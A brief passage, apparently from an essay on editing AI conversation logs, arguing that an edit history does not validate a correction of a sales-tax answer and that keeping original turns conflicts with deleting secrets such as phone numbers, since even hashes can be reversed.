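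A log of the edit doesn't make the correction right. If the organization does owe sales tax, the log will accurately show the buyer replacing a true statement with a false one. The log also doesn't establish why the model added tax, because the original trace may have left out the real cause. And a log kept outside the context doesn't affect the next answer, so the software could store every version and still give the model $3,336.

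Keeping every original turn also conflicts with removing secrets. If someone deletes a customer's phone number from a conversation, a history that preserves the old text still contains it. The record should instead show who removed something, when, and from which turn, without keeping the number. Even a hash of the number could expose it, because someone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match.
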